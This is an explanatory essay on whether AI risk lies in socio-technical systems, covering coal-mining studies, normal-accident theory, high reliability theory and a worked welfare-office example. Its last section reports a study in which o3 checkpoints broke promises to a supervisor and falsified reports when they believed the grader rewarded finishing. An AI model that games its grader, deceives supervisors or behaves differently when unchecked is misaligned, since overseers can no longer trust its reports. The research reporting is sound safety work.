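# Is AI risk inherent in socio-technical systems, human oversight included, and what follows for policy?

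## What does it mean to say that risk lies in a socio-technical system?

A socio-technical system is a technology and the people, organisations and rules through which it works, considered as a single unit. Examples include an airline, or a hospital ward with its monitors. Engineers, sociologists and, more recently, governments describe artificial intelligence in these terms because the same model can do good in one office and damage in another. To say that risk lies in the system means that harm depends on how the parts fit together, so someone who inspects only the model will miss some of the risk. People often call such risk "inherent", a word that can mean at least three different things, with different implications for government policy.

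### The coal faces

The term "socio-technical system" comes from British coal mining. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute, a London research body, was seeking ways to raise industrial productivity without much new capital. Coal was the country's chief source of power and the state had just nationalised the mines, but output was not keeping pace with mechanisation. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalled that miners were leaving for factory jobs and that absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20%.

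The machinery had brought in "longwall" working, with long coal faces, large crews, one task per man, and supervisors to coordinate the work. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire. On a new seam there, the Haighmoor, he found small groups that swapped jobs and shifts and largely ran themselves. Productivity was high and accidents were rare. The men had revived habits from before mechanisation and adapted them to the new conditions. Trist concluded that engineers had been wrong to let the machinery determine how people worked. A mine's output and its miners' satisfaction both depended on how well the people and the equipment fitted together.

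The Haighmoor seam also had a different physical layout, so it could not show on its own that the organisation of work made the difference. A later study in Durham, reported by Trist, Higgin and colleagues in *Alternative Work Organizations*, came closer. It compared two longwall faces in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay. On the "composite" face, 41 men rotated through the tasks and shared their pay equally.

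| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Output, as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Working time spent outside the production cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Shifts lost to absence of all kinds | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Shifts lost to accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Weeks worked without losing a production cycle | 12 | 65 |

Most of the wasted time on the conventional coal face was spent on work that one group created for another. The fillers, who shovelled out the coal and were paid by the ton, took little care in setting the roof supports, which made extra work for the crew that moved the equipment on the next shift.

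The comparison covered only one pair of coal faces, and Trist and his co-authors thought it enough to establish the direction of the effect but not its size. Shifts lost to accidents are also a rough measure of danger, since they depend partly on how readily an injured man stays at home. Even so, a crew that used the same technology but organised itself differently had about half the accident absence, though it still had accidents.

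The word is now used in AI policy, though not always with its original meaning. In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a brief from the research institute Data & Society, Chen and Metcalf (2024) observed that official documents sometimes leave the term undefined, citing the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as an example. Other writers use it for any interaction between technology and society, which is accurate but tells the reader almost nothing. NIST, the US standards agency, states in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) that AI systems are "inherently socio-technical" and explains this in one line. Chen and Metcalf also suspected some technologists of using the word to place hard social problems outside the engineers' job, which is nearly the opposite of what Trist meant.

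### A welfare office as one system

A usable definition names the parts. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, lists three kinds: technical artefacts, human agents and institutions.

An imaginary benefits agency handles 10,000 claims a month. A model scores every claim and flags 500 as possible fraud. A caseworker opens each flagged file and decides whether to stop the payment. Managers set a target for how many files a caseworker closes in a day. A claimant who loses the payment can appeal. The model is the artefact. The caseworker, the managers and the claimant are the people, while the target, the appeal procedure and the benefits law are institutions. The example is simplified but plausible. Dobbe discusses a Dutch scandal in which authorities that used a risk-scoring system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud.

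Dobbe, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, advises including in the system the conditions over which its designers have some control. By that test, the daily target is part of the system, but the date on which a claimant's rent is due is not, even though that date may determine how badly things turn out.

### Hazard, risk and residual risk

Leveson's field, system safety, treats accidents as failures to control a whole system, not only as failures of its parts. Its basic term is "hazard", a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. In the welfare office, the hazard is that the agency has stopped an honest person's payment. A claimant with savings may have only a bad week, while one whose rent is due may lose their home. The agency cannot choose which of these people it meets, but it can affect how many honest claimants have their payments stopped and for how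 long, which is why safety engineers focus on hazards. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, counts any undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss as an accident, whether or not it involves a crash.

Risk is the probability of a harmful event combined with the size of the harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Some invented figures show how the two relate and how an agency can get them wrong.

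Suppose that 300 of the 500 flagged claims are honest, which is 3% of all claims. Before launch the agency runs a trial. Caseworkers get half an hour per file and wrongly confirm one honest claim in ten. Half of the people they wrongly refuse appeal and win. The chance that a claim ends in a lasting wrongful refusal is then

0.03 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.0015, or 15 claims in every 10,000.

That is the probability half of the residual risk. The other half, the size of the harm, is months without income.

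Now the office opens, and managers set a target that leaves ten minutes per file. Caseworkers wrongly confirm half of the honest claims. They also have no time to write down reasons, so the refusal letters contain none, and only one wrongly refused claimant in five manages a successful appeal:

0.03 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.012, or 120 claims in every 10,000.

The risk is eight times the estimate, with the same model and the same staff. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version of this mistake, in which organisations multiply the failure probabilities of separate components, assume that each is low, and then ignore the result. Multiplying is fine in itself, but the agency measured its caseworkers and its appeals under conditions that no longer held once the target was in place.

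Accountants use "inherent risk" to mean the risk that exists before any controls, which here would be the 300 honest claims the model flags. In debates about systems, the phrase means risk that arises from how people build and run the whole system, so fixing any single part does not remove it.

### Approving, monitoring and governing

Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system and have the power to correct, override or stop it. The term covers jobs that have little in common.

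One form of human oversight is case approval, usually known as a "human in the loop", in which the caseworker must confirm each flag before the payment stops. Another is monitoring with power to intervene. A supervisor reads no files but watches the daily numbers, and can suspend the model if flags jump from 500 a month to 900. A third is institutional oversight of the whole programme, in which a board, an auditor or a legislature looks at a year of appeals and complaints, and can change the target, order a new model or close the scheme.

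Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight more sharply and define both terms more narrowly. They reserve "control" for operational measures, before or during use, that prevent failures, and "oversight" for governance and review after the fact. In their terms, the caseworker exercises control, and an appeal is remedial oversight because it repairs a wrong that has already happened. They add that oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to some act of control, so an auditor's discovery of the 120 wrongful refusals helps no one until someone acts on it.

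All of these jobs can be assigned on paper and still fail in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor holds, in a checklist on automated decisions (EDPS, 2026), that how well human oversight works depends heavily on how it is designed and implemented. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the checklist includes trained users with authority to disregard an output, logs, escalation procedures, appeals, and root-cause analysis after failures. No single person could supply all of that. A caseworker with a queue of files cannot investigate why the model keeps flagging the same neighbourhood, and a board that meets every quarter cannot help this month's claimants in time. DLA Piper also warns that a person may be "in the loop" according to a governance document but have little time in the actual workflow, which is the imaginary agency's problem.

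An analyst also has to choose whether to treat the overseer as part of the system, a choice that is easy to overlook. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line, whose human quality inspectors can be treated as an outside check on the line or as part of it. They regard this as a decision for management, but one with practical effects. An analysis that places the welfare caseworker outside the system shows her only as a safeguard and leaves out her ten-minute limit. If she is included, her error rate becomes a property of the system, as the model's is, and everything around it can influence it. *The Missing Variable* (2025) notes, for example, that a highly reliable AI system combined with untrained, inattentive operators can produce a culture of complacency. An analysis that places the operators outside the system cannot represent that effect.

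### Three claims in one word

"Risk is inherent in AI systems" can mean, first, that some risk always remains, which hardly anyone disputes. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of that report, no combination of current methods eliminates AI failures. Kroll and colleagues likewise hold that interventions can reduce risk but never "solve" it. Bridges and aspirin also carry some risk that cannot be removed. The claim alone is no reason to forbid anything, but it does mean that someone must decide how much risk to accept.

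The phrase may also mean that risk arises from interactions and not from one part. Kroll and colleagues take this view when they describe the harms of AI as "inherently produced by the interactions" between people, technology, organisations and incentives. They stress that accidents can happen even when no component has failed. (Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" is a famous and stronger relative of the idea.)

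The welfare office's target of ten minutes a file and its model are each a fault only in combination with the other. Ten minutes would be ample if the model's flags were nearly always right, and the model would do tolerably well if the office allowed half an hour. A better model would not by itself solve the problem. If engineers halved the number of honest claims it flags, from 300 to 150, wrongful refusals should also halve, from 120 to 60. But if caseworkers came to trust the improved flags and now confirmed 80% of the honest claims flagged, there would be 150 × 0.80 × 0.80, or 96, wrongful refusals, and most of the expected improvement would be lost.

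The objection is right that a manager chose the target and can answer for it. Tracing harm to interactions still leaves people responsible, and Chen and Metcalf argue that it extends responsibility to developers, the organisations that deploy AI, and regulators.

The third claim, that nobody can bring the risk down to an acceptable level, is much stronger. People infer it from the other two, but it does not follow from them. Suppose the legislature decides to tolerate at most 20 lasting wrongful refusals in 10,000 claims. At 120, the agency is far above the limit. It then drops the target, restores the half hour and requires written reasons, and the figure returns to 15. The remaining risk still depends on how the model, caseworkers and appeals work together, but it is now within the limit. The agency could also reduce the harm a wrongful refusal does by continuing payments until it has decided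 each appeal.

This work takes staff time. At ten minutes each, 500 files take about 83 hours a month; at half an hour they take 250. An agency may decline to pay for that, and the risk then stays high because of its decision. Kroll and colleagues argue that before many famous disasters people likewise knew of the dangers and did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons. The National Coal Board received the Durham findings and, by Trist's account, did not dispute them, but its priorities lay elsewhere. If anything, tracing risk to interactions gives a government more places to act. A Knight First Amendment Institute publication lists data sets, models, organisational processes and professional training among the parts of a system that "coproduce" harms.

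The welfare example has two limits. First, its result depends on where the legislature drew the line. Because some risk always remains, no redesign would make the scheme acceptable to someone who will accept no wrongful refusals. Second, the office is an easy case, because its model can only flag or not flag, the files can wait for a human reader, and the agency can pay back most of what it wrongly withholds. Manheim and Homewood point out that control depends on a known system and sufficient feedback, and that designing controls becomes impossible once the context shifts or the system's scope of action has no bounds. They think it far from clear that robust control of the most advanced AI systems will ever be possible, and they cite other researchers who argue that it is fundamentally impossible. The strongest claim could turn out to be true of those systems, but showing it would take evidence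 about what their operators can observe and how fast they can act on it.

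## Are accidents inevitable in complex systems?

The best-known theory of accidents is also based on whether operators can see what is going wrong and whether they have time to act. The American sociologist Charles Perrow set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book about reactors, chemical plants, aircraft and other hazardous technologies. He concluded that some of these technologies will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. Writers on AI have since borrowed the theory. Engineers have criticized it, though they often accept most of its premises.

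### Perrow's argument

In 1979 more than half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to Perrow's later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, the accident resulted from four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have dealt with any one failure, but the combination produced instrument readings that were correct yet misleading. The crew followed their training and cut back the high-pressure injection of water, which made things worse. Perrow credits the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with saving the rest of the core. Investigators blamed the operators, but Perrow wrote, "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

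Perrow argues that any part of such a system can fail, including the procedures and the staff, because people design, build and run it. Designers add safeguards, but occasionally two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way that no designer foresaw, get past the safeguards and confuse the operators. If the failures also spread faster than anyone can step in, part or all of the system goes down. Perrow calls this a "normal accident", or a system accident. By "normal" he means that the possibility is built into the system, though such accidents can still be very rare.

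Two properties make a system vulnerable to accidents. Interactive complexity is the potential for unplanned interactions that operators cannot see or quickly understand. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier stage has a lot of interactive complexity. An assembly line has little, because a fault in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end. Tight coupling means that one part's failure spreads to others before anyone can intervene. Typically the process cannot be delayed, its steps must come in a fixed order, and there are few spare staff or supplies. Perrow plotted the two properties against each other.

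| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, military early warning |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, welfare agencies |

When a dam breaks, engineers can easily understand what happened, but nobody can contain the damage. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it can recover from problems, for example by finding a substitute for an absent teacher. Perrow worried about technologies that combine unexpected interactions with failures that are hard to contain, and thought society should abandon, shrink or redesign some of them.

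Those technologies also need both central and local control, which Perrow thought difficult, and perhaps impossible, to combine. Tight coupling makes central control necessary, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But the systems are also complex enough to need local control, since only the people beside the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults.

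### Safeguards that fail together

The obvious remedy for a part that may fail is a second one. Suppose a plant has two safeguards, each of which fails 1 time in 100 when the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, both fail together

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 time in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood, or a technician who makes the same mistake twice. That cause strikes 1 time in 1,000. The remaining failures, 9 in 1,000 for each safeguard, are still independent:

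0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.00108, or about 1 time in 900.

The two safeguards fail together nearly eleven times as often as their designer believed. Adding a third safeguard that the same cause can disable barely helps, since all three would still fail together about 1 time in 1,000. If the failures were independent, that would happen 1 time in a million.

The space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, had backup rubber seals, called O-rings, in its booster rockets. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) notes that the primary ring's failure caused the backup to fail, and that having a backup had made managers overconfident about launching in cold weather. A safety device can also start an accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) recounts how part of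 the core of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan melted in 1966 after a piece of zirconium, which engineers had installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and stopped the flow of coolant.

The political scientist Scott Sagan extended the point from equipment to people. He suggested that extra guards can leave a site less secure because of shared errors, because guards shirk when they can rely on one another, and because managers who feel protected take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security force and found support for two of these three ideas. But Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that Sagan's ideas prove only that planners should think carefully about how many guards to use, which Sagan accepts. More guards might still do a lot of good. The arithmetic above supports Bunn,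 since two safeguards that fail together 1 time in 900 are much better than one that fails 1 time in 100.

### The aircraft carriers

In the mid-1980s, researchers at Berkeley began studying organisations that ran hazardous operations with few accidents. These included the US Navy's aircraft carriers, where jets take off and land on a short, moving deck among fuel and live weapons. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) report in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* that almost the whole crew of a carrier changes every forty months or so, and that probably no single person in the Navy is familiar with every task. Perrow's theory suggests that such an operation should go badly.

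The researchers attributed the carriers' success largely to constant training. All but the most junior people aboard were teaching someone else while learning their own jobs. When the Navy cut two weeks from one ship's preparation to save money, the crew had to finish training in the middle of a demanding exercise, and Rochlin and colleagues observed that the risks rose. The crews also seemed to have found a way around Perrow's problem of command. The formal hierarchy was steep, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to halt everything on seeing danger, and nobody punished a sailor who turned out to be wrong.

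This work grew into high reliability theory, which holds that the right organisation and management can make even very hazardous technology extremely safe. Karl Weick, another of its founders, and his co-authors later named five traits of organisations that achieve this: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, sensitivity to operations, commitment to resilience and deference to experience.

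Naval flying became safer. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that 776 US naval aircraft were destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. These counts are not adjusted for how much the Navy flew each year. Carriers also acquired angled decks and better landing aids over the same decades, so good organisation cannot explain all of the improvement.

The carriers may not even be the kind of system Perrow had in mind. A carrier in peacetime can usually delay or divert an aircraft, which gives it slack. Air traffic control, another favourite example of the Berkeley group, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart, so controllers have time to correct mistakes. Dulac and colleagues conclude that both systems are loosely coupled and that their safety record, if anything, supports Perrow. The sailor's power to halt operations also works only because stopping is nearly always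 safe at sea. Leveson and colleagues report that at busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway.

### Sagan's test

Sagan tried to settle the matter using the history of US nuclear weapons. His cases, according to a review of *The Limits of Safety*, included the Cuban missile crisis, the early-warning system and the crash of a B-52 bomber at Thule in Greenland. This was a fair test of high reliability theory, which should have held up well for forces that had money, discipline and every reason to avoid an accident.

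Sagan's *The limits of safety* describes a pilot who deliberately turned on both arming switches for his aircraft's nuclear bombs, and false warnings during the Cuban crisis that convinced some radar operators the country was under attack. According to Perrow, Sagan found high reliability theory inadequate and gave two reasons that Perrow had underplayed: people in such organisations understand only part of what is going on, and groups within them protect their own interests. As a result, the organisations often failed to learn from accidents or drew the wrong lesson. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes his conclusion that the problems "reflect the inherent limits of organizational safety". Sagan also thought the military had done better than anyone should have expected.

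Leveson and colleagues observe that a near miss can be read as evidence that the country was lucky or that its defences were robust. Sagan's findings about learning are harder for high reliability theorists to dismiss. They consider learning from accidents essential, and an organisation that draws the wrong lesson has failed to learn, whether or not a bomb went off. This is good evidence against their account of how safety works, but it does not show that an accidental detonation is inevitable.

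### Reliable and unsafe

The safety engineer Leveson thinks both schools confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses. Leveson and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed into Mars. As its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, which was normal and expected. The software engineers had been told that such a signal would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut the engines off. Every part met its requirements, but nobody had accounted for how the legs and the software would interact. Neither backup equipment nor diligence by individual workers would have removed that flaw.

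In the same paper, Leveson and her co-authors criticize Perrow's chart. They argue that if it were right, industries in the dangerous corner would have more accidents, and they do not. Commercial aviation is remarkably safe, while mining, which Perrow considered less risky in this respect, has always been dangerous. Some of this criticism misreads Perrow. They cite chemical plants as an example of dangerous "manufacturing" that he put in the safe corner, but he listed chemical plants separately, among the dangerous systems. He also never denied that mines are deadly. He said that their accidents usually come from the preventable failure of one component.

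The critics' better objection is that coupling is a design choice. Perrow treated a whole industry as one point on the chart, although engineers can build looser or tighter versions of the same system. They can remove a hazard, replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or separate parts that don't need to be connected, and these measures often make a system simpler. Leveson later built a method of hazard analysis around this approach. The critics overstate their case when they write that Perrow considered only redundancy, since he recommended redesign himself and believed that almost all systems that start out complex and tightly coupled become less so. Both sides use air traffic control as an example of loosening. They still disagree largely about whether owners will pay for the looser design, which is usually less efficient, and Perrow doubted that they would.

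### How often, and across how many sites?

"Inevitable" means little until someone supplies a rate and an exposure. Return to the plant with two safeguards, and suppose that it needs them once a year and has an accident only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the yearly chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000. For one plant over 30 years, that comes to about 0.3%, and its manager could reasonably call an accident unlikely. A regulator responsible for 100 such plants has 3,000 plant-years to worry about:

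1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.26, or a 26% chance of at least one accident.

The pessimist and the optimist could be describing the same plants. If a tenth of the failures share a cause, the yearly chance is about 1 in 900 and the regulator's figure rises to roughly 96%.

The likely harm from an accident has to be estimated separately from the chance that one happens. Perrow puts the death toll of the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India at between 4,000 and 10,000. He also cites a US government calculation that American plants had 17 releases with the same catastrophic potential in 20 years. None caused a comparable disaster, because the wind, the hour or the number of people nearby was different. A mass disaster happens only when many things go wrong at once, and Perrow suspected that this is one reason people in power keep building risky plants.

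All of these calculations assume that the rate stays the same. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen thought that it usually gets worse. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes an organisation as working within three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe operation. Managers push away from economic failure and workers push away from unacceptable workload, so both push the organisation towards unsafe operation, even if nobody intends to. Where a system has several layers of defence, a breach in one has no immediate effect, so people may not notice that they have used up their safety margin.

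One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and timetable each made choices that looked sensible locally, but none of them could see how those choices added up. Rasmussen thought that if an extra precaution had removed the final trigger, a different trigger would probably have set off the accident later. The imaginary welfare office in the previous section drifted in the same way when its managers cut the time for each file to ten minutes.

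The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process in her 1996 study of the Challenger launch. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the O-rings on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more like an acceptable part of flying. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and found that the people involved mostly believed they were following the rules. Exceptions became routine in the shuttle programme. Dulac and colleagues report that at any time it had more than 3,000 waivers, which allowed flights to go ahead with unresolved problems, for a little over 4,000 critical components.

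Drift makes accidents more likely. If the yearly chance of an accident at each of those 100 plants starts at 1 in 10,000 and doubles every ten years, the chance of at least one accident in 30 years is about 50%, compared with 26% if the risk stays constant. But the pressures behind drift come from budgets, targets and competition, which owners and governments can alter. Rasmussen had limited faith in safety campaigns, because they work only while someone keeps them up, and preferred to show people where the limits of safe operation are.

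### Could any evidence refute the theory?

In its loosest form, the theory is compatible with any safety record, since it treats every accident as inevitable and every absence of accidents as temporary. But a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, which is why *A Limit to Safety* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), rejects the inference that nuclear detonations are unlikely because none has struck a populated area since 1945. Leveson and colleagues rely on the absence of any accidental detonation in more than 60 years. Even if the chance had been 1% a year, however, the probability of 60 years without one would have been about 55%.

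Perrow decided that Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were not system accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes. This removed some of the most famous disasters of the period from his evidence. He also admitted, in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues reproduce, that he might have judged some systems complex and tightly coupled partly because he knew they had many accidents. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* raises a further objection: complexity and coupling are conditions, and a condition cannot normally produce an accident without some event to set it off. Perrow's theory gives no estimate of how often such events occur.

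A comparative version would be testable. Researchers would measure each plant's complexity and coupling from its design, before looking at its accident record, and then compare accident rates among plants with similar hazards. Perrow mentions a study of chemical plants by Wolf and Berniker that did something like this and supported him. He also acknowledged evidence against his view. When computers rolled over to the year 2000, many small failures occurred but did not spread, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

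### Does AI meet the two conditions?

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"* (2018) that even narrow AI applications are prone to such failures, because they are often part of opaque, tightly coupled networks in competitive settings. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy made a similar case in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023). They expect algorithms that interact directly with one another to create tight coupling, and think it "only a matter of time" before a normal accident occurs. They may well be right, but like most such predictions, this one does not include an accident rate.

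AI fits Perrow's first condition, complexity, fairly well. His signs of complexity include limited understanding, feedback loops and indirect information, and developers learn what a large model will do mostly by testing it. But one part that nobody understands does not make the whole system complex in his sense. For example, a chatbot that drafts letters for one clerk is an opaque part of a very simple system. A system becomes more complex when the model's output feeds into other software or later returns to the model as data.

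Coupling depends almost entirely on how people use the model. Perrow put welfare agencies in the complex but loosely coupled corner of his chart. The imaginary benefits office belongs there as long as a caseworker reads each flagged file before the payment stops, because a file can wait and a colleague can check it again. If the agency instead lets the model stop payments by itself and sends its decisions automatically to the housing department and the tax office, one wrong flag can cost a family its income, rent support and tax credit overnight. The office has then moved into the dangerous corner, even though the model is the same. AI therefore has no single place on the chart, for the reason Leveson gave about nuclear power.

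AI also makes the two calculations more worrying. An obvious safeguard for one model is a second model that checks its work. If both learned from much the same data, or one company built both on the same base, they will probably share many blind spots. If each misses 1 dangerous case in 100 and half of those misses have a common cause, both will miss the same case about 1 time in 200, so the second model only halves the risk. Exposure is also large. A model that makes a million decisions a day will make a serious mistake about every ten days, even if its rate of serious mistakes is only one in ten million. Some failure is then inevitable in the ordinary sense of the word, and whether it turns into a disaster depends on the coupling.

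### Accidents that begin in procurement

Perrow and his opponents both concentrate on systems already in use. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) argues that this is too late for military software. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90% of the decisions that matter for safety were made at the concept stage. American contractors have usually built such software using the "waterfall" model, a fixed sequence that starts with requirements and leaves testing by operators until near the end. By the time soldiers report a problem with a screen, it is too expensive to redesign.

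During the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The Patriot's software lost precision when it ran for a long time. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long without a restart. Ding argues that the failure happened because the people who wrote the software knew too little about the people who used it, and that neither theory explains this. The cause was well understood, so it was not a mysterious interaction, and a better safety culture in the army would not have fixed the code.

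Ding's main cases are less clear-cut. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after reporting that the climbing aircraft was descending. An engineer who had worked on the ship's Aegis combat system had pressed for a display that showed whether a target's altitude was rising or falling, but his employer had not provided one, which supports Ding's argument. But the computer may also have reassigned the airliner's tracking number to another aircraft without alerting the crew, which is the kind of unforeseen interaction Perrow described. Ding replies that proper development should have caught this too. He concedes that Perrow's theory largely explains one of the Patriot's three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003, because radars working close together had produced false missile tracks. Training exercises had already shown that the system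 had wider trouble telling friend from foe.

Ding does not claim to have replaced the older theories. He suggests that poor procurement can explain why an armed force ends up with a complex, tightly coupled system that its operators cannot manage. His evidence for the remedy is thinner than his evidence for the problem. It consists of one success, the planning software for the 2021 airlift from Kabul, which an Air Force team had developed in short cycles with its users. When the number of flights overwhelmed the software, the team fixed it within 12 hours. The operation lasted 17 days, and a mishap might have left a plane without a refuelling tanker. Ding thinks software that changes continuously may not be appropriate for nuclear command and control.

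## Does the risk come from the AI model or from its use?

Ding traced some military accidents back to contractors who had finished their work years earlier. A similar question for AI is how much of the risk already exists when a developer finishes training a model, and how much appears only when someone uses it. If most of the risk is in the model, a government can concentrate on a few developers and test their products before release. But if most comes from use, the government has to deal with thousands of hospitals, banks and welfare offices, and it will learn little from testing at the developer.

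The two views partly reflect two professions. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) observes that traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout and the speed limit. People who work on the safety of the most advanced AI models usually study questions that do not depend on one application, such as whether a model could evade human control. The paper calls the first approach "downstream" safety and the second "upstream" safety.

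### Why a model cannot judge its own use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known downstream argument in their 2024 newsletter essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They point out that a phishing email, which tricks someone into clicking a dangerous link, is just an email. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the attacker never has to show the model. To ensure that a model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to stop it writing emails. Propagandists can likewise ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context themselves.

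Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, in the systems that attackers target. Email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses stop phishing messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor also want companies that host models to review each account's past activity, because an analyst who can read hundreds of queries can judge a user's intentions much better than a model that has to decide from one.

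Their claim is narrower than their title suggests, because the essay is mainly about misuse and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents or to models that learn to game their training. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful however they are used, so developers should train models to refuse to produce them. They originally made the same exception for sexual images of adults who had not consented, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented.

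The argument also depends on how much context the model has. An AI agent that reads a user's files and browses the web has more than a chatbot that receives a single request, though a careful attacker can still split a job into innocent-looking pieces. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves propose judging a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. In 2024 they judged this risk to be low for open models that find software vulnerabilities. A more capable model could overturn that judgement even if attackers and defences stayed the same, and the difference would then come from the model.

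An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute extends the downstream view from misuse to harm in general. It argues that current practice starts with a dangerous capability and reasons forward to possible harms, when it should start with harm to people and work back to everything that helped produce it. The essay gives the example of Hurricane Katrina, after which the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system because the levees had failed. Run-down public services and other infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. The essay asks policymakers to begin by mapping the technical and organisational factors that contributed to a given harm, and to bring in outside experts so that companies do not just examine themselves.

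Hurricane Katrina is an awkward example for an argument against concentrating on one component, because levees that held would have saved lives, as would better public services. Working back from harm is also easiest when the harm has already happened, and it helps regulators less with a capability nobody has had before.

### What training leaves in the model

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This is sensible, but it leaves open what a model could contribute apart from its capabilities. Research on training suggests one possibility is a disposition that stays with the model wherever it is used.

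Developers train many models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers intended, or it might learn to do whatever the grader seems to reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, these two kinds of model behave the same way, so nobody can tell them apart by observing their behaviour.

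In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to separate the two. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version further on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who demand honesty. For the other, the documents swapped these preferences. The researchers gave the grader and the leaders opposing preferences because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might believe that everyone else wants the same.

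Both copies were then given a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. The early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

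The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The models again sided with the grader more as training went on, while their choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and company leaders, changed much less. This makes it less likely that the later versions were simply better at absorbing documents. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, acknowledges that the evidence of growth comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The extra training may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend.

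The early and late versions were given the same task, so the growth in the gap came from the model. Those who place the risk downstream can fairly answer that people at OpenAI chose the grader and the training tasks, so the disposition also came from an organisation. But a hospital or welfare office that buys such a model has no say in its training. The buyer may also miss the problem, because a model that responds to signs of grading can do well in a trial and worse once nobody is checking.

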